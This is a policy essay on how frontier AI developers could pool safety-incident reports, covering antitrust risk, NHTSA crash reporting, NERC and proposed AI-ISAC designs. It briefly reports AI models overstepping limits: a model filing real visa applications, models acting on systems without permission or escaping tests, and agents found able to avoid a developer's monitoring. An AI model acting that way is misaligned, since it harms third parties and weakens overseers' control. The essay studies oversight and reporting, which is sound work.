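The argument became much more heated on September 12, 2026, when Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on developers to slow down together. He wrote that the government would need to issue a "narrow waiver" for certain safety conversations. The Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, publicly supported the proposal the same day. Sam Altman of OpenAI later said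 the company did not need to wait for an exemption before starting work.

Four subscribers to AI services sued the companies on September 18 in federal court in California. Their complaint, *Buist v. Anthropic*, alleges that the companies agreed to improve their competing products more slowly, which would make paid subscriptions less valuable. The plaintiffs are suing on behalf of subscribers nationwide and want triple damages and an order to stop the conduct. They live in Florida and California, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*.

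The complaint relies almost entirely on what executives said in public. According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), the plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the other executives' replies as acceptance. They also cite a statement by OpenAI's policy chief that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs do not allege that the safety concerns are fake, and after *Professional Engineers* they do not need to.

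The subscribers' harder task is to show that the companies agreed to do something definite. An executive can support a slowdown in principle without promising to delay any particular model. The subscribers would also have to show that they received worse products than they would have without the agreement, even though new models were still appearing every few weeks. As of December 2026, no ruling had been reported on whether the case could proceed.

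The plaintiffs cite Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew their conduct was legally risky. If courts accept that reasoning, lawyers may advise a careful developer against asking for permission, because plaintiffs could later use the request against it in a lawsuit. The plaintiffs say they do not object to companies seeking an exemption, the Associated Press reported. Their complaint still shows how a company can make its legal position worse by asking for one and then going ahead without an answer.

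Three days after Amodei's essay, FTC chair Ferguson said that people should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that want new regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time. Ferguson worried that regulation would keep new competitors out while the exemption let existing ones cooperate, but described this as a personal opinion (Godoy 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). The companies later approached Congress and federal regulators about an exemption broad enough to cover a coordinated slowdown. The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", meaning the companies' attempt to protect themselves from competitors (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*).

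This objection is strong against letting the leading developers decide together how fast to improve their products. They could set a pace that suits their finances, and outsiders would find it hard to tell whether safety had required it. The objection is weaker against an exemption for exchanging facts about dangers. A new developer would gain from those facts if it could join the exchange on fair terms, so Congress could make open membership a condition of the exemption.

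The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a panel of experts how the law should treat rival AI firms that agree to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities. Most rejected a formal antitrust exemption, and the most common view was that agency guidance would be useful. Several recommended business review letters. One expert cited *Professional Engineers* to argue that agencies should not weigh safety benefits against harm to competition, and another preferred direct regulation of AI.

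The Chamber is a business lobby that chose its own panel, and it published selected answers without giving a count. The responses are still informative because few of the experts wanted Congress to intervene, even though they came from different political camps. However, the question was about slowing down, so their opposition is weak evidence of how they would view an exemption limited to sharing jailbreaks or test results.

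Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the companies' request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse", but they also want a structure for safety talks until Washington provides better leadership. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues from a corporate lawyer's perspective that developers already have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. The government could also convene the talks itself.

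Most well-founded antitrust fears concern agreements to slow down. *Buist*, the administration's criticism and the Chamber's question were all about the pace of development, and existing law gives developers good reason to be nervous about promising one another a delay. Sharing results from unreleased models carries a moderate risk, which a developer can reduce by leaving out commercial details. For jailbreaks and faulty test environments, the main cost is paying lawyers to confirm that the exchange is legally safe. The Frontier Model Forum's members took about a year to settle their information-sharing agreement, but they signed it without a new antitrust exemption. Antitrust law therefore does little to explain why a developer would have kept quiet about the 2026 testing incidents.

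## What can a regulator's pool do that a consortium's cannot?

Antitrust law leaves AI developers free to warn one another about most dangers, but a consortium cannot make them do it. The case for having a regulator run the pool rests on four powers that consortia usually lack:

1. A regulator can compel every firm to report, including firms that would never join a consortium.
2. It can make them all use the same definitions.
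3. It knows which firm sent each report, so it can compare firms by name.
4. It can order a firm to change a dangerous product.

A regulator with all four powers should find dangers that a consortium would miss, and get them fixed. Critics doubt that the powers work this well in practice. They argue that firms required to report disclose as little as they can, official definitions fall behind the technology, agencies have too few staff, and fear of punishment makes firms less candid.

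### Powers on paper and in practice

A regulator can bring in firms that would otherwise stay out by compelling them to join. Government ownership alone does not have this effect. The US government runs Automated Indicator Sharing without compelling companies to join, and the program lost most of its participants.

A legal duty to report ensures that a report is filed, but not that it is useful. In its *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the US, allows for 20 minutes of a lawyer's time on every automated-driving crash report. A pilot's voluntary report can explain why the crew made a mistake, but a lawyer has good reason to keep such an explanation out of a mandatory report.

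Official definitions do fall behind technology. Before 2021, carmakers' regular safety reports to NHTSA did not identify vehicles with automated driving, arrived only once a quarter, and covered a death only if somebody had already alleged a defect. But consortia can be slow too. The Frontier Model Forum took until November 2026 to propose a common scale for rating jailbreaks, 20 months after its members agreed to share them.

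Drug regulators can combine rival firms' data in common terms and detect risks that a single trial could easily miss. Companies have to submit their trials to get a drug approved, so the regulator already holds rivals' results. In 2004 the US Food and Drug Administration combined 24 short trials of nine antidepressants in more than 4,400 children and teenagers. The companies had described suicidal behavior inconsistently, so outside experts reclassified the cases without knowing who had taken a drug. About 4 percent of patients on a drug had suicidal thoughts or behavior, compared with 2 percent on a placebo. An average trial had about 180 patients. If half took the drug, there would have been roughly four cases among them and two among those on a placebo, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The agency then required its strongest type of warning on antidepressants.

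A regulator's power to order changes does little good if the regulator doesn't use it. The FAA could have moved the helicopter route near Washington before the 2025 collision but did not. It also never gave its own airline inspectors the national trends from ASIAS. Kolt and colleagues want any agency that receives AI developers' safety reports to be able to protect and analyse them, and to be independent enough to respond impartially. Such an agency could get legal authority quickly through legislation, but it would need longer to hire experts.

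The evidence is mixed on whether fear of punishment makes companies candid. NHTSA says most companies contact it directly after a particularly noteworthy crash, before filing the formal report. They know a report is due anyway and may want the agency to hear their account first. But in October 2023 a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a General Motors company, dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco, and Cruise left the dragging out of its reports to NHTSA. The threat of punishment may have given Cruise a reason to hide it. Because reporting was a legal duty, NHTSA could still punish the omission once it came to light, and in 2024 Cruise agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty.

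### What the Standing General Order collects

NHTSA's Standing General Order, which required Cruise to report, is one of the best tests of whether compulsory pooling works for a new technology. NHTSA served the order on 108 companies in June 2021, according to Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021). The order now names 106 companies, and any other company has no duty to report until NHTSA adds it.

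The order covers automated driving systems and Level 2 driver-assistance systems. An automated driving system, such as a robotaxi's, does all the driving under at least some conditions. A Level 2 system steers and controls speed, but a human driver must watch the road throughout.

Under NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), a company must report a serious crash if either kind of system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it. Serious crashes include those in which someone dies or goes to the hospital, an airbag deploys, or a vehicle hits a pedestrian or cyclist. The company has five days to report after it hears about the crash from any source, including a news story or a customer's complaint. A company that fails to report fully and truthfully risks a penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series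 of violations.

The Frontier Model Forum warns that short deadlines can produce unreliable reports if companies are expected to have already found the cause. NHTSA deals with this by asking companies for whatever they know, even if unverified, and requiring an update when they learn something important. It expects updates for only 9 percent of driver-assistance crashes and 4 percent of the more serious automated-driving crashes.

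### What it revealed

The reports have led to investigations. In October 2024 they prompted NHTSA to investigate Tesla's Full Self-Driving, a driver-assistance system, in about 2.4 million vehicles, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). The agency examined whether the system failed to detect when its view of the road was impaired and to warn the driver. It closed this preliminary evaluation in March 2026. A carmakers' consortium might have spotted the same pattern, but it could not have forced Tesla to hand over records or recall cars.

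The order has been much less successful at showing how often these systems crash. The NTSB reviewed the driver-assistance reports that carmakers filed from July 2021 through December 2025. Tesla filed 2,439 of them, about 85 percent of the total, and nine other carmakers each filed fewer than ten.

Tesla's cars may crash more often with the system on, or their owners may use it more. But Tesla also finds out about far more of its crashes, because its cars send data to the company automatically. Tesla listed those transmissions as the source in 83 percent of its reports. For the other carmakers together, the share was about a quarter, judging from the NTSB's figures.

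A carmaker can miss even fatal crashes involving its own cars. In early 2024, two Ford cars in hands-free mode hit stationary vehicles at highway speed, killing one person in San Antonio and two in Philadelphia. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash nearly two weeks later, from a post on an online forum, and of the Philadelphia crash after about a month, when NTSB investigators called. Ford's cars transmitted some driving data, but the company had not designed its data collection programs to detect crashes.

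Suppose two carmakers' systems are equally safe and each has 20 reportable crashes. If the first company detects 90 percent of its crashes and the second detects 10 percent, the first will file 18 reports and the second will file 2. The company that monitors its cars properly will look nine times as dangerous. NHTSA acknowledges this problem in *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the web page where it publishes the data, and warns readers not to treat the reports as representative of all crashes.

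The order therefore covers nearly every relevant firm, but only the crashes that those firms know about. Consumer Reports (2026) wants companies that are technically able to monitor their vehicles to be required to find and report crashes. The NTSB went further in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), recommending that NHTSA require new cars with Level 2 systems to notify the manufacturer of reportable crashes. That would be a stronger remedy than a larger fine for late reports, because a company cannot report a crash it does not know about.

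Good monitoring does not guarantee prompt reports either. In August 2025, NHTSA was looking into crash reports that Tesla had submitted several months or more after the crashes, according to Claims Journal (2025). Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection and said it had fixed it. NHTSA was still demanding information that October, in *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025).

### The missing mileage

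NHTSA does not require companies to report how many vehicles they have on the road or how far those vehicles travel. Suppose one robotaxi company has 100 crashes in 50 million miles and another has 20 in 5 million. The first has five times as many crashes but half the crash rate, 2 per million miles against 4. A reader of NHTSA's data would see only the crash counts and could not calculate the rates.

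The NTSB asked NHTSA to collect mileage reports in 2017, before the order existed, and in 2020 it rated NHTSA's response unacceptable. NHTSA refused again in May 2026. In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), it explained that the order is meant to give early warning of defects, not to produce "apples-to-apples" scorecards, and that it can ask for mileage when it investigates a company.

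That explanation is only partly convincing. One terrible crash can justify an investigation whatever the mileage, but crash rates would help an agency with limited staff choose which company to look at first. Mileage would be most useful for robotaxis, because their operators usually know about every crash. It would help less for driver assistance until carmakers detect crashes equally well, because dividing an incomplete count by an accurate mileage gives a misleading rate.

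NHTSA also cited the burden on companies, but the existing burden is small. The agency estimates that the whole program takes 19,208 hours of work a year and costs about $2.4 million annually, or about $22,000 for each of the 110 companies it expects to cover.

A voluntary partnership between NHTSA and carmakers has supplied some of the missing context. To interpret the uneven crash reports, the NTSB used the partnership's market figures, which showed that 54 percent of the 2023 models studied could keep themselves centered in a lane. Tesla, which filed most of the crash reports, was not part of that study.

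### The 2025 amendment

NHTSA loosened the order in April 2025, with effect from June 16.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital treatment or a struck pedestrian or cyclist | Report within one day, update within ten | Report within five days |
| Driver-assistance crash in which a vehicle needs towing but nothing more serious happens | Report within five days | No report |
| Minor automated-driving crash | Report every one | Report if damage probably exceeds $1,000, or if the automated vehicle hit something or was the only vehicle involved |
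| Month with no crashes | Confirm that there is nothing to report | No report |
| Crash involving several reporting companies | Each reports | One reports, unless another has different information |

Most of these changes probably did little harm. NHTSA often took several days to follow up on a report, so a one-day deadline kept companies' staff on call over weekends without speeding up the agency's work. Minor bumps in which another car hits a stationary robotaxi are also less likely to reveal a defect.

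NHTSA's decision to end the monthly confirmation is harder to defend. A company that wrongly confirmed it had nothing to report was making a false statement to a federal agency. Now a company that sends nothing makes no statement, which brings back some of the ambiguity that makes free-riding hard to detect in a voluntary pool. The new thresholds also make crash counts from before and after June 2025 hard to compare.

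NHTSA has also declined to collect near misses, citing the extra work for companies. It can still investigate events that did not end in a crash, but it must learn of them in other ways. ASIAS, by contrast, receives routine flight data and pilots' accounts of events that harmed nobody. NHTSA's power to demand reports is less useful if it does not demand those that could reveal a danger before anyone is hurt.

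The order runs for three years from April 2025. NHTSA plans to make it a permanent regulation, which would give the agency another chance to ask for data on mileage and near misses.

### AI developers' reporting duties

California, New York and the European Union have each passed a law requiring developers of the most advanced AI models to report serious incidents. The table uses the version of New York's RAISE Act that the state agreed to in December 2025. The EU's deadlines come from its code of practice, which developers can follow to show they comply with the AI Act.

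| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | August 2, 2025, with fines possible from August 2, 2026 |
| Models covered | Those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | Frontier models, defined much as in California | Those with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | European AI Office |
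| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Each of the three receiving bodies can combine reports from different developers, so each could serve as a regulator's pool. None of the laws creates a single pool for all three, so a report to California will not automatically reach Brussels.

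California's Office of Emergency Services must also let the public report incidents, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). A security researcher who finds something a developer has withheld can therefore tell the state directly. From 2027, the office must publish an anonymized summary each year, McGuireWoods (2025) notes. There was still no official count of incidents in early December 2026.

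The count may be very low, because California's definition of an incident is so narrow. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains that losing control of a model, or having its weights (the numbers that make it work) stolen, counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but the California Assembly's analysis of the bill described such a risk as one that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* adds a fourth kind of incident, deliberate evasion of safeguards, which the law limits to a model that deceives its own developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

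California's law would probably not have required developers to report most of the 2026 testing incidents, because nobody is known to have been hurt, and at Anthropic and Meta the cause was a configuration error, not a deceptive model. The state could therefore have received every required report without learning that four developers had similar problems with the same contractor.

The EU's code comes closer to covering such events. It gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving a model, including a cyberattack, even if no one is injured. A developer could still argue that a particular intrusion was not serious.

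European law also applies to developers outside the Frontier Model Forum. If Mistral, xAI or a Chinese company offers a covered model in the EU, it has the same duty to report as OpenAI. Meta, a forum member, refused to sign the code but still has to comply with the act.

The laws differ most in what officials can do after a report arrives. The European Commission can require a developer to reduce a risk, and can restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the market. California's attorney general can seek penalties from a developer that fails to report or misleads the state, but SB 53 does not let the Office of Emergency Services order a change to a model. The office mainly coordinates the response to disasters such as wildfires and earthquakes, so it will need to find people who understand AI.

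California's law requires large developers to send the state their assessments of catastrophic risks from models they use internally, as ZwillGen points out. Competitors would run an antitrust risk by sharing these assessments with one another, but state officials can compare them all because each developer reports separately to the state. A consortium's data steward could do something similar, but only for developers that agreed to take part.

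### What the public and injured people can learn

NHTSA publishes its crash reports every month, with the company's name and the vehicle's model. Someone hurt by a robotaxi can search the reports for similar crashes and give a lawyer a reason to ask the company for more records. Companies can ask the agency to keep three items confidential: the version of the driving system, whether the vehicle was operating in conditions it was designed for, and the written description of the crash.

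Tesla used that option more than any other robotaxi company. Electrek, a news site that covers electric vehicles, reported that Tesla had withheld the description of every crash involving its automated driving system until it released all 17. Most did not seem to be the system's fault, but Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* reported that at least two happened while remote operators were driving. In one, the operator drove over a curb and into a metal fence. NHTSA had access to the full descriptions all along, so Tesla kept only the public from learning that some of the danger came from remote driving.

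Tesla still withholds most of the detail in its driver-assistance reports. In *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*, Electrek is matching those reports one by one to fatal crashes that local news covered as ordinary accidents. Without this matching, families might never learn that the system was on.

Consortia disclose much less about individual firms. Passengers cannot find out from ASIAS which airline had a problem, and outsiders usually cannot see what members report to an ISAC or through the Frontier Model Forum.

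Injured people can still sue a firm and demand its records, though courts have disagreed about whether safety reports are protected. In 1997 a federal judge in Florida gave pilots' ASAP reports limited protection in lawsuits over an American Airlines crash near Cali, Colombia. In 2008 a federal judge in Kentucky refused to recognize such a privilege in a case about a Comair crash. Even a plaintiff who obtains one airline's reports usually cannot see the pooled data. The plaintiff might find three warnings in that airline's records but not learn that ten other airlines had received the same warning, which could be the best evidence that the danger was foreseeable.

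A regulator's pool can be as closed to outsiders as a consortium's. California exempts developers' incident reports from its public records law. There are also so few developers that an anonymous summary may have to be vague to keep readers from guessing who reported what. How much outsiders learn therefore depends more on the disclosure rules than on who runs the pool.

Publishing reports does little to discourage candour when other people can see the event anyway. A crash on a public road leaves witnesses, damaged vehicles and often a police report. NHTSA makes a similar argument for publishing most of its form, since police and existing crash databases already make that kind of information public. When an AI model misbehaves in a private test, the developer may be the only one who knows, so publishing the developer's name would discourage testing and reporting much more.

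For private near misses, a sensible compromise is to give the regulator the developer's name and publish only a description of the failure. This makes it harder for customers to compare developers, but it keeps developers willing to report. The case for secrecy is much weaker once a model has entered another company's systems, because the victim has a right to know what happened and other companies may need to check their own systems.

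### Scores on the five yardsticks

The scores for mandatory reporting mostly reflect the Standing General Order, since the AI laws do not yet have much of a record.

| | ASIAS | ISACs | Frontier Model Forum | Mandatory reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | High for airlines, at 99% of operations, but the Army was outside | Medium: many members, but they can leave, as most of MS-ISAC's did after it began charging | Low: six developers, without xAI, Mistral or any Chinese company | High for firms, but patchy for events, because carmakers miss many crashes |
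| Comparability | Medium: analysts recode pilots' reports, but had no standard definition of a close encounter | High for technical traces, which software can match exactly | Low so far: a common scale for jailbreaks is only a proposal | Medium: one form and one set of definitions, but no mileage and unequal detection |
| Candour | High: pilots report their own mistakes under protection from discipline | Medium: a malicious web address is easy to share, a firm's own failure is not | Unknown: no published counts, and no public sign of a private warning in the 2026 incidents | Low to medium: firms report events they might have hidden, but some reports are late or incomplete |
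| Quality of analysis | Medium: skilled analysts, but few in-depth studies, and they missed the danger near Washington | Medium: analysts check reports quickly, but few studies measure how many attacks the alerts stop | Unknown: the forum has not said whether anyone studies all six firms' reports together | Medium: reports lead to investigations, but NHTSA does not calculate crash rates |
| Action | Medium: airlines can decline a remedy, and the FAA can impose one but may not | High for simple threats, which each member can block itself | Low to medium: members can fix their own models, but nobody can make them | High where the regulator can order a recall or withdrawal, low under California's AI law |

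## Can an industry pool and a regulator be combined?

Joining an industry pool to a regulator, and controlling what information passes between them, is one way to get both candour and the power to order changes. US electricity companies have worked under such an arrangement for years, and AI developers and governments are now trying other versions.

### The wall inside NERC

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) is a non-profit that writes security and reliability standards for the high-voltage grid. Once the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves a standard, US power companies must follow it and can be fined more than $1 million a day for a violation. NERC also runs the Electricity Information Sharing and Analysis Center (E-ISAC), where the same companies exchange warnings about cyberattacks and physical attacks.

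A utility might find an intruder on a control-center computer who got in because staff had missed a software update that the standards require. Describing the attack to E-ISAC would help other utilities but also reveal the utility's own violation. To address this, NERC separates E-ISAC from its enforcement staff. E-ISAC staff have no enforcement duties, and NERC forbids them to pass on possible violations they learn about there. NERC's auditors can still penalize the missed update if they find it themselves.

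Both sides of the wall ultimately answer to the same chief executive and board. A utility therefore has to trust NERC to keep the wall in place under pressure, such as after a large blackout.

Nobody has published a good measure of that trust. NERC's standards require utilities to report certain cyber incidents to E-ISAC, and in 2016 they reported none. A Department of Homeland Security (DHS) team responded to 59 incidents in the energy sector that year, as FERC pointed out when it ordered broader reporting in 2018. But the energy sector includes oil and gas, and the standard then covered only incidents that had compromised or disrupted tasks needed for reliability. This narrow definition probably explains the lack of reports more than distrust does. Utilities must now also report attempted attacks.

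Better evidence comes from a voluntary program that E-ISAC manages, in which utilities install devices that copy data about traffic at the edge of their networks. According to the Department of Energy, the participating utilities serve at least three-quarters of US electricity customers. Utilities would be unlikely to take part if they expected the data to reach NERC's auditors. But a national laboratory analyzes the data, so utilities may be relying partly on the laboratory rather than on NERC to keep E-ISAC's data from its auditors.

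### An AI center with government members

The US AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC), according to Cybersecurity Dive. DHS would set it up with the Commerce Department's AI testing center and the White House's cyber director. Companies could already voluntarily report AI incidents to the government under a playbook that CISA (2025) published in January.

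Progress was slow, and DHS had announced no launch by early December 2026. In February 2026, a senior CISA official said the plan was still a "pre-decisional memo" and gave no completion date, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). Officials also wanted to avoid duplicating what companies had already built. IT-ISAC, the information technology companies' own center, had made a similar argument in *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*, though it had an interest in keeping the work.

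The government moved faster on a different pool. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order of June 2, 2026, directed the Treasury to form a voluntary clearinghouse with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure within 30 days. *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) reports that the White House announced it in mid-July. Members share information about flaws that AI models have found in ordinary software, so that they don't all search the same programs and can fix the worst flaws first. A hospital might learn that its database needs a patch, but the clearinghouse was not set up to tell AI developers such as OpenAI that another developer's model had escaped from a test.

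A process for reporting AI incidents began to take shape in October, after Anthropic disclosed that a model had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a real State Department website. The model was supposed to fill in a practice form, which had failed to load. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that a new White House task force responded that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and put a Pentagon official, Emil Michael, in charge of designing the process. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) quotes the task force's warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated."

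A month later, the task force was looking for ways to make companies less afraid to report. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a post on a software company's news blog, reported that officials had urged agencies to limit regulatory liability for 12 months for companies that report. EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026), which drew on Reuters, described only a discussion of possible approaches and no new legal protection. Developers would be unwise to rely on the protection Emergent described. CISA, the agency with the most experience of such sharing, was missing from public discussion of the task force. Experts quoted in Geller's *As the White House touts its AI task force* (2026) said this could hamper its work with infrastructure operators.

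Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, propose a fuller design. They point out that the Action Plan's center would serve the industries that use AI but leave out the companies that develop it. They would admit OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, four data center operators, and the NSA, FBI, CISA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. Companies would contribute incident reports and details of new attacks. The agencies would supply warnings about foreign hackers and unpublished software flaws. The Frontier Model Forum cannot offer these warnings because it has no government members.

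For *AI Security Priorities* (2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues asked more than 20 leaders in industry, government and civil society what would most improve AI security. Better sharing of information and incidents ranked second in importance. The paper leaves open whether an ISAC, a government forum or a mixed body should run the sharing, but recommends that it cover near misses. Several of its authors work for Irregular, the contractor at the center of the 2026 testing incidents. They have seen several developers' tests from the inside, and they disclose that other recommendations in the paper could bring Irregular business.

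Legal protection is the weakest part of these plans. Banerjee and Aarne want DHS to create a safe harbor for sharing information about attacks on AI models, such as poisoned training data, which existing antitrust protection may not cover. But a DHS policy would not stop a private plaintiff from suing, so Congress would have to act. When DHS recently replaced an older council for critical infrastructure companies, it also left out the liability protections that members had valued most, according to Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*.

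FBI membership is also a problem, because the June order that created the clearinghouse told the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. A developer whose model enters a stranger's systems by accident has probably committed no crime, since the main federal hacking law requires intent, but its lawyers would still hesitate to let engineers describe the event to FBI agents. An AI-ISAC with the FBI as a member would need a separation like NERC's, so that agents who work with the center could not pass its reports to investigators.

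### One evaluator inside two rivals

METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, now works inside two competing developers. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) that it had given six METR staff access much like an employee's, and compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. In mid-November, OpenAI named METR as one of four outside assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

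An embedded evaluator can find problems without waiting for a firm to report them, including problems the firm has missed. In October METR published the results of a three-week test of the system OpenAI used to monitor its AI agents. Two researchers, one from METR and one from Redwood Research, found several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring. They also found that OpenAI had not been monitoring reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns by trial and error. OpenAI now monitors all of these runs for its most capable models.

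Other developers might have the same gap. A bank examiner who discovers a fraud at one bank can check for the same scheme at another, because both banks answer to the same authority. METR has access only because each company allows it, and neither company is publicly known to have let METR share confidential findings with the other.

METR can share anything it has published with any developer. It may also be able to use a finding from one company to decide what to ask the other, without revealing the finding. After finding unmonitored runs at one company, for example, its staff could ask the other whether it monitors such runs, without explaining why. Any question to OpenAI would have to fall within the scope it has agreed with METR.

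The companies also have some control over what METR publishes. Anthropic cannot veto a report but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask METR to delay publication. These powers are reasonable where a report would help attackers avoid monitoring, but companies can also end up removing the details a competitor's engineers most need. In an October review of Anthropic's risk report, METR wrote that examples withheld from the public version had led it to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than public evidence suggested. Outsiders could read that judgment but could not use the examples to check their own systems.

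Developers could fix much of this by contract. Each could agree in advance to let METR send the others a short instruction, such as "check whether you monitor training runs", when METR finds a danger they probably share. METR would then act as a data steward as well as an evaluator.

### Government testing institutes

The UK's AI Security Institute and its US counterpart examine several developers' models by agreement. They pool information by running tests, so they can measure rival models in the same way. The UK institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 drew on tests of more than 30 models. Its testers had found a way around the safeguards of every system they examined, but experts needed about 40 times as long to do this with the newer of two models released six months apart. A single developer could not have produced these findings from its own models.

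The institutes can also get flaws fixed without legal powers. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that the US institute had found two security flaws in its ChatGPT agent, and that the company had fixed them within one business day. OpenAI had a strong reason to cooperate, since attackers could have used the flaws against its customers. A developer might be slower to accept a finding that required it to delay a profitable model.

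Tests reveal only what the testers look for. An institute that measures whether a model can carry out a cyberattack will not learn that the developer's test network was open to the internet unless the developer reports it. To do the work of ASIAS, an institute would need access to incident records as well as models.

The June order gives US agencies a way to see more models. Developers may let the government examine their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners, and agencies will use classified tests to assess the models' cyber abilities. Using the same tests would make the results comparable, but secrecy would limit who could learn from them. The order lets officials share assessments with developers "as appropriate" and rules out using its framework as a basis for compulsory licensing.

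The US institute, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, is poorly placed to run a large pool. It is tiny, has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). Its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about its independence, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). Developers may share less with an institute if they think politicians will see the results.

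### What an ASIAS for AI would collect

ASIAS combines pilots' accounts with flight recorder data, and an AI pool could use similar sources. Engineers would write accounts of what a model did and how they found out. Developers' monitoring systems would supply routine data, such as how often models try to access computers without permission.

The accounts would be too few for statistical analysis. At Anthropic's rate of about one incident in every 47,000 test runs, six developers that each made 10,000 runs would have an average of 1.3 incidents between them and about a 14% chance of three or more. Analysts would have to take a single good account seriously, then use the routine data to check whether other developers had the same problem.

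They would also need common definitions, which Gekker and colleagues consider a prerequisite for nearly all other work on sharing. The visa episode could count as one incident or as 20. Anthropic's three testing incidents involved six runs, so another developer with the same experience might report six. A workable rule would count every run in which a model acts on a system it has no permission to use, whether or not anyone is harmed. This rule would have covered the incidents that Google kept quiet. Developers would also report their total number of runs, so that those that test more would not look more dangerous.

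### Who would hold the data, and who would be safe

The steward needs technical skill, independence from the developers, and some distance from officials who can punish them. MITRE meets these requirements fairly well, and since 2024 it has run a small scheme for sharing anonymized AI incidents. The Frontier Model Forum has its members' trust but depends on their support. METR has unusual access, but developers might tell its evaluators less if everything they said went into a pool.

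The government has signaled that it will not excuse developers from liability in general. *If AI is going to destroy humanity* (Pringle, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September 2026, "we cannot absolve you of responsibility." A pool does not need protection that broad. Congress could bar regulators and plaintiffs from using a report as evidence but let them prove the same facts from other records. A company whose model damaged a hospital's computers would still have to pay for the damage, but warning its competitors would not leave it worse off. As in aviation, the protection could exclude crimes and deliberate falsehoods.

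Developers would also need a reason to join. The government could reserve its classified warnings for companies that contribute incident reports, which might attract xAI. It would not attract Chinese developers, which would be unwilling to report their failures to a body that includes the NSA. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026) proposes a mutual insurer owned by the developers. It would enforce standards, have members review one another's incidents and pool safety research. Each member's money would be at risk if another member was careless, much as it is for nuclear operators. But with so few members, one disaster could cost more than they had all paid in.

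### Why removing names may not hide the source

An AI pool would have far fewer possible senders than ASIAS, and each recipient could rule itself out. For example, an unnamed report in a pool of six developers might mention a few details, such as that a contractor ran the test and that the model could control a web browser. This example assumes that each detail has a one in two chance of fitting any given developer other than the sender, independently of the rest.

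A recipient has four wrong candidates to eliminate. If the report contains k details, each wrong candidate fits all of them with probability (1/2)^k. The chance that only the true sender fits is therefore

(1 − (1/2)^k)^4

With 41 airlines, a recipient has 39 wrong candidates, so the exponent is 39 instead of 4.

| Details in the report | Chance that only the sender fits, 6 developers | Chance that only the sender fits, 41 airlines |
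|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | Almost 0% |
| 2 | 32% | Almost 0% |
| 3 | 59% | 0.5% |
| 4 | 77% | 8% |

Real details may overlap, which would make them less revealing than this. But AI developers know a lot about one another's products and release dates, and even a guess that narrowed the field to two companies could embarrass both.

The steward could remove more details, but engineers need some of them to find the fault, as they would have needed Irregular's name in 2026. Publishing only totals would not solve the problem either, because under the old five-provider rule for health-care surveys, the pool could not publish anything about a problem that only four of the six developers had data on.

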